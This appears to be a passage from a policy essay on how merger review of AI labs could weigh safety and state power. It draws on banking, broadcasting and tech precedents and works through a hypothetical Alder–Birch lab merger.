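Mergers between labs may affect safety and political power, so reviewers could arguably consider both openly. Britain already allows merger review to look beyond competition. A minister who intervenes on public-interest grounds must accept the competition authority's findings on competition, decide whether the public interest outweighs them, and publish the decision.

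The merger of Lloyds TSB and HBOS in 2008 shows the attraction and the danger of this system. HBOS was close to collapse during the banking crisis. On 13 October the government announced it would put £17 billion into the two banks, which would give it about 43% of the merged company. The competition authority advised that the merger might well harm competition in current accounts, small-business banking and mortgages. On 31 October the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation because he judged that financial stability mattered more. Parliament had added financial stability to the list of permitted grounds only a week earlier, while the review was under way.

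The government had a strong case for approving Lloyds's takeover of HBOS, because a failed HBOS could have brought down other banks. But it was also about to own a large part of the merged company. Even if Mandelson was sincere, outsiders could not tell whether the government was protecting the banking system or its own investment. The government had published the competition authority's advice, however, so the public knew what competition would be lost. Objectors were able to challenge the decision in court, though they lost. The European Commission, which polices state aid, later made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches.

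American media mergers show what can happen when the test is vaguer. The FCC has to decide whether a transfer of broadcasting licences serves the "public interest", which can cover almost anything. In July 2025 Paramount, the owner of CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's merger with Skydance, which had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias. The FCC's chairman denied any link between the approval and the lawsuit. A competition reviewer could hardly have justified considering either promise, but under the FCC's test both counted in the deal's favour.

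Safety is also a broad idea. A reviewer could find evidence that having fewer labs would be safer or more dangerous, so a judge would have trouble overruling either conclusion.

Conditions on a clearance carry the same risk unless they address a harm that the reviewer has identified. When the European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, it required ten years of free licences for cloud gaming services because it feared that Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from them. Requiring a merged lab to keep two separate safety teams might also address an identified harm if reviewers had found that the labs competed on safety, but requiring it to build a data centre in a particular state would not.

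One compromise would let safety and concentrated power count against a merger but never in its favour. The EU already applies roughly this rule to national governments, which may block or restrict a merger to protect interests such as security or media plurality but cannot allow one that the Commission has prohibited. In the United States, the rule would prevent an official whose government profited from approval from using safety as an excuse to approve. An official biased against a merger could still abuse the rule, but would have to convince a judge.

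This would disadvantage people who believe consolidation makes AI safer, because they could no longer use that argument to save a merger. They could still ask Congress to require the safety measures directly or to authorise a particular merger by law. Either would take a public vote instead of a private agency decision.

### A merger of two labs

Suppose the US government owns 5% of each of two American labs, Alder and Birch. Alder is worth $600 billion and Birch $200 billion. Alder offers $250 billion in cash for Birch, and investors expect the combined business to be worth $80 billion more than the two labs separately. Birch's owners would gain $50 billion and Alder's the remaining $30 billion. The table shows what the government would gain at that price and at a higher one.

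| What the state owns 5% of | Alder pays $250 billion | Alder pays $270 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Birch only | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Alder only | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Both | $4 billion | $4 billion |

With equal holdings, the state neither gains nor loses from the price Alder pays, so officials have no reason to favour either side in the negotiations. They still have a reason to want the merger, because the state stands to gain $4 billion from it. That gain is the same whether the $80 billion comes from training one set of models instead of two or from charging customers more, although the law treats those very differently.

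If the state also owned 5% of every rival lab, it would profit more from a merger that hurt customers by raising prices than from one that made the merged lab more efficient. If higher prices let the rivals gain $40 billion as well, the state's total gain would rise to $6 billion. If the merged lab instead became more efficient and took $40 billion of value from its rivals, the state would gain only $2 billion.

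Non-voting shares would keep the state from supporting the deal at a shareholders' meeting, and an independent fund manager would not lobby for it, but neither change would reduce the $4 billion gain. A cash levy on each unit of output would replace that gain with a small loss if the merger raised prices. The levy is the only one of these limits that would reverse the incentive, but Congress would have to adopt it before the merger.

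Now suppose that the head of the Antitrust Division once advised Alder and steps aside. The deputy takes over, but the president can have the deputy removed too. The commerce secretary calls to say that the country needs a champion against China, and the call goes into the public log. The staff want to issue a second request, but senior officials let the 30-day waiting period expire.

Under the current rules, the federal review would end there, and the public would learn almost nothing. If officials had to publish their reasons, they would have to explain why they had counted cheap, freely downloadable models as competitors and so put the merged lab's share at, say, 28%. A reader could compare that market with the one the department described in its last AI case. The log would show the secretary's call. None of this would stop the merger, but it would give a state attorney general much of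 the evidence for a lawsuit.

California sues a week later, and the CMA and the European Commission open their own reviews. The labs could wait for the foreign decisions, which might take a year, or the administration could threaten tariffs to speed them up. California would have to ask a judge for an injunction, and if the judge refused, the labs could immediately begin combining their staff, computing power and models.

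Banking law has a way to prevent that. If the Justice Department sues to stop a bank merger within the short period allowed, the merger has to wait until the court rules, unless the judge decides otherwise. Congress could apply the same rule to any merger involving a company in which the federal government owned shares, and extend it to lawsuits by the states. If the department or a state sued in time, Alder and Birch would normally have to stay separate while a judge, whom the president could not dismiss, examined the deal.
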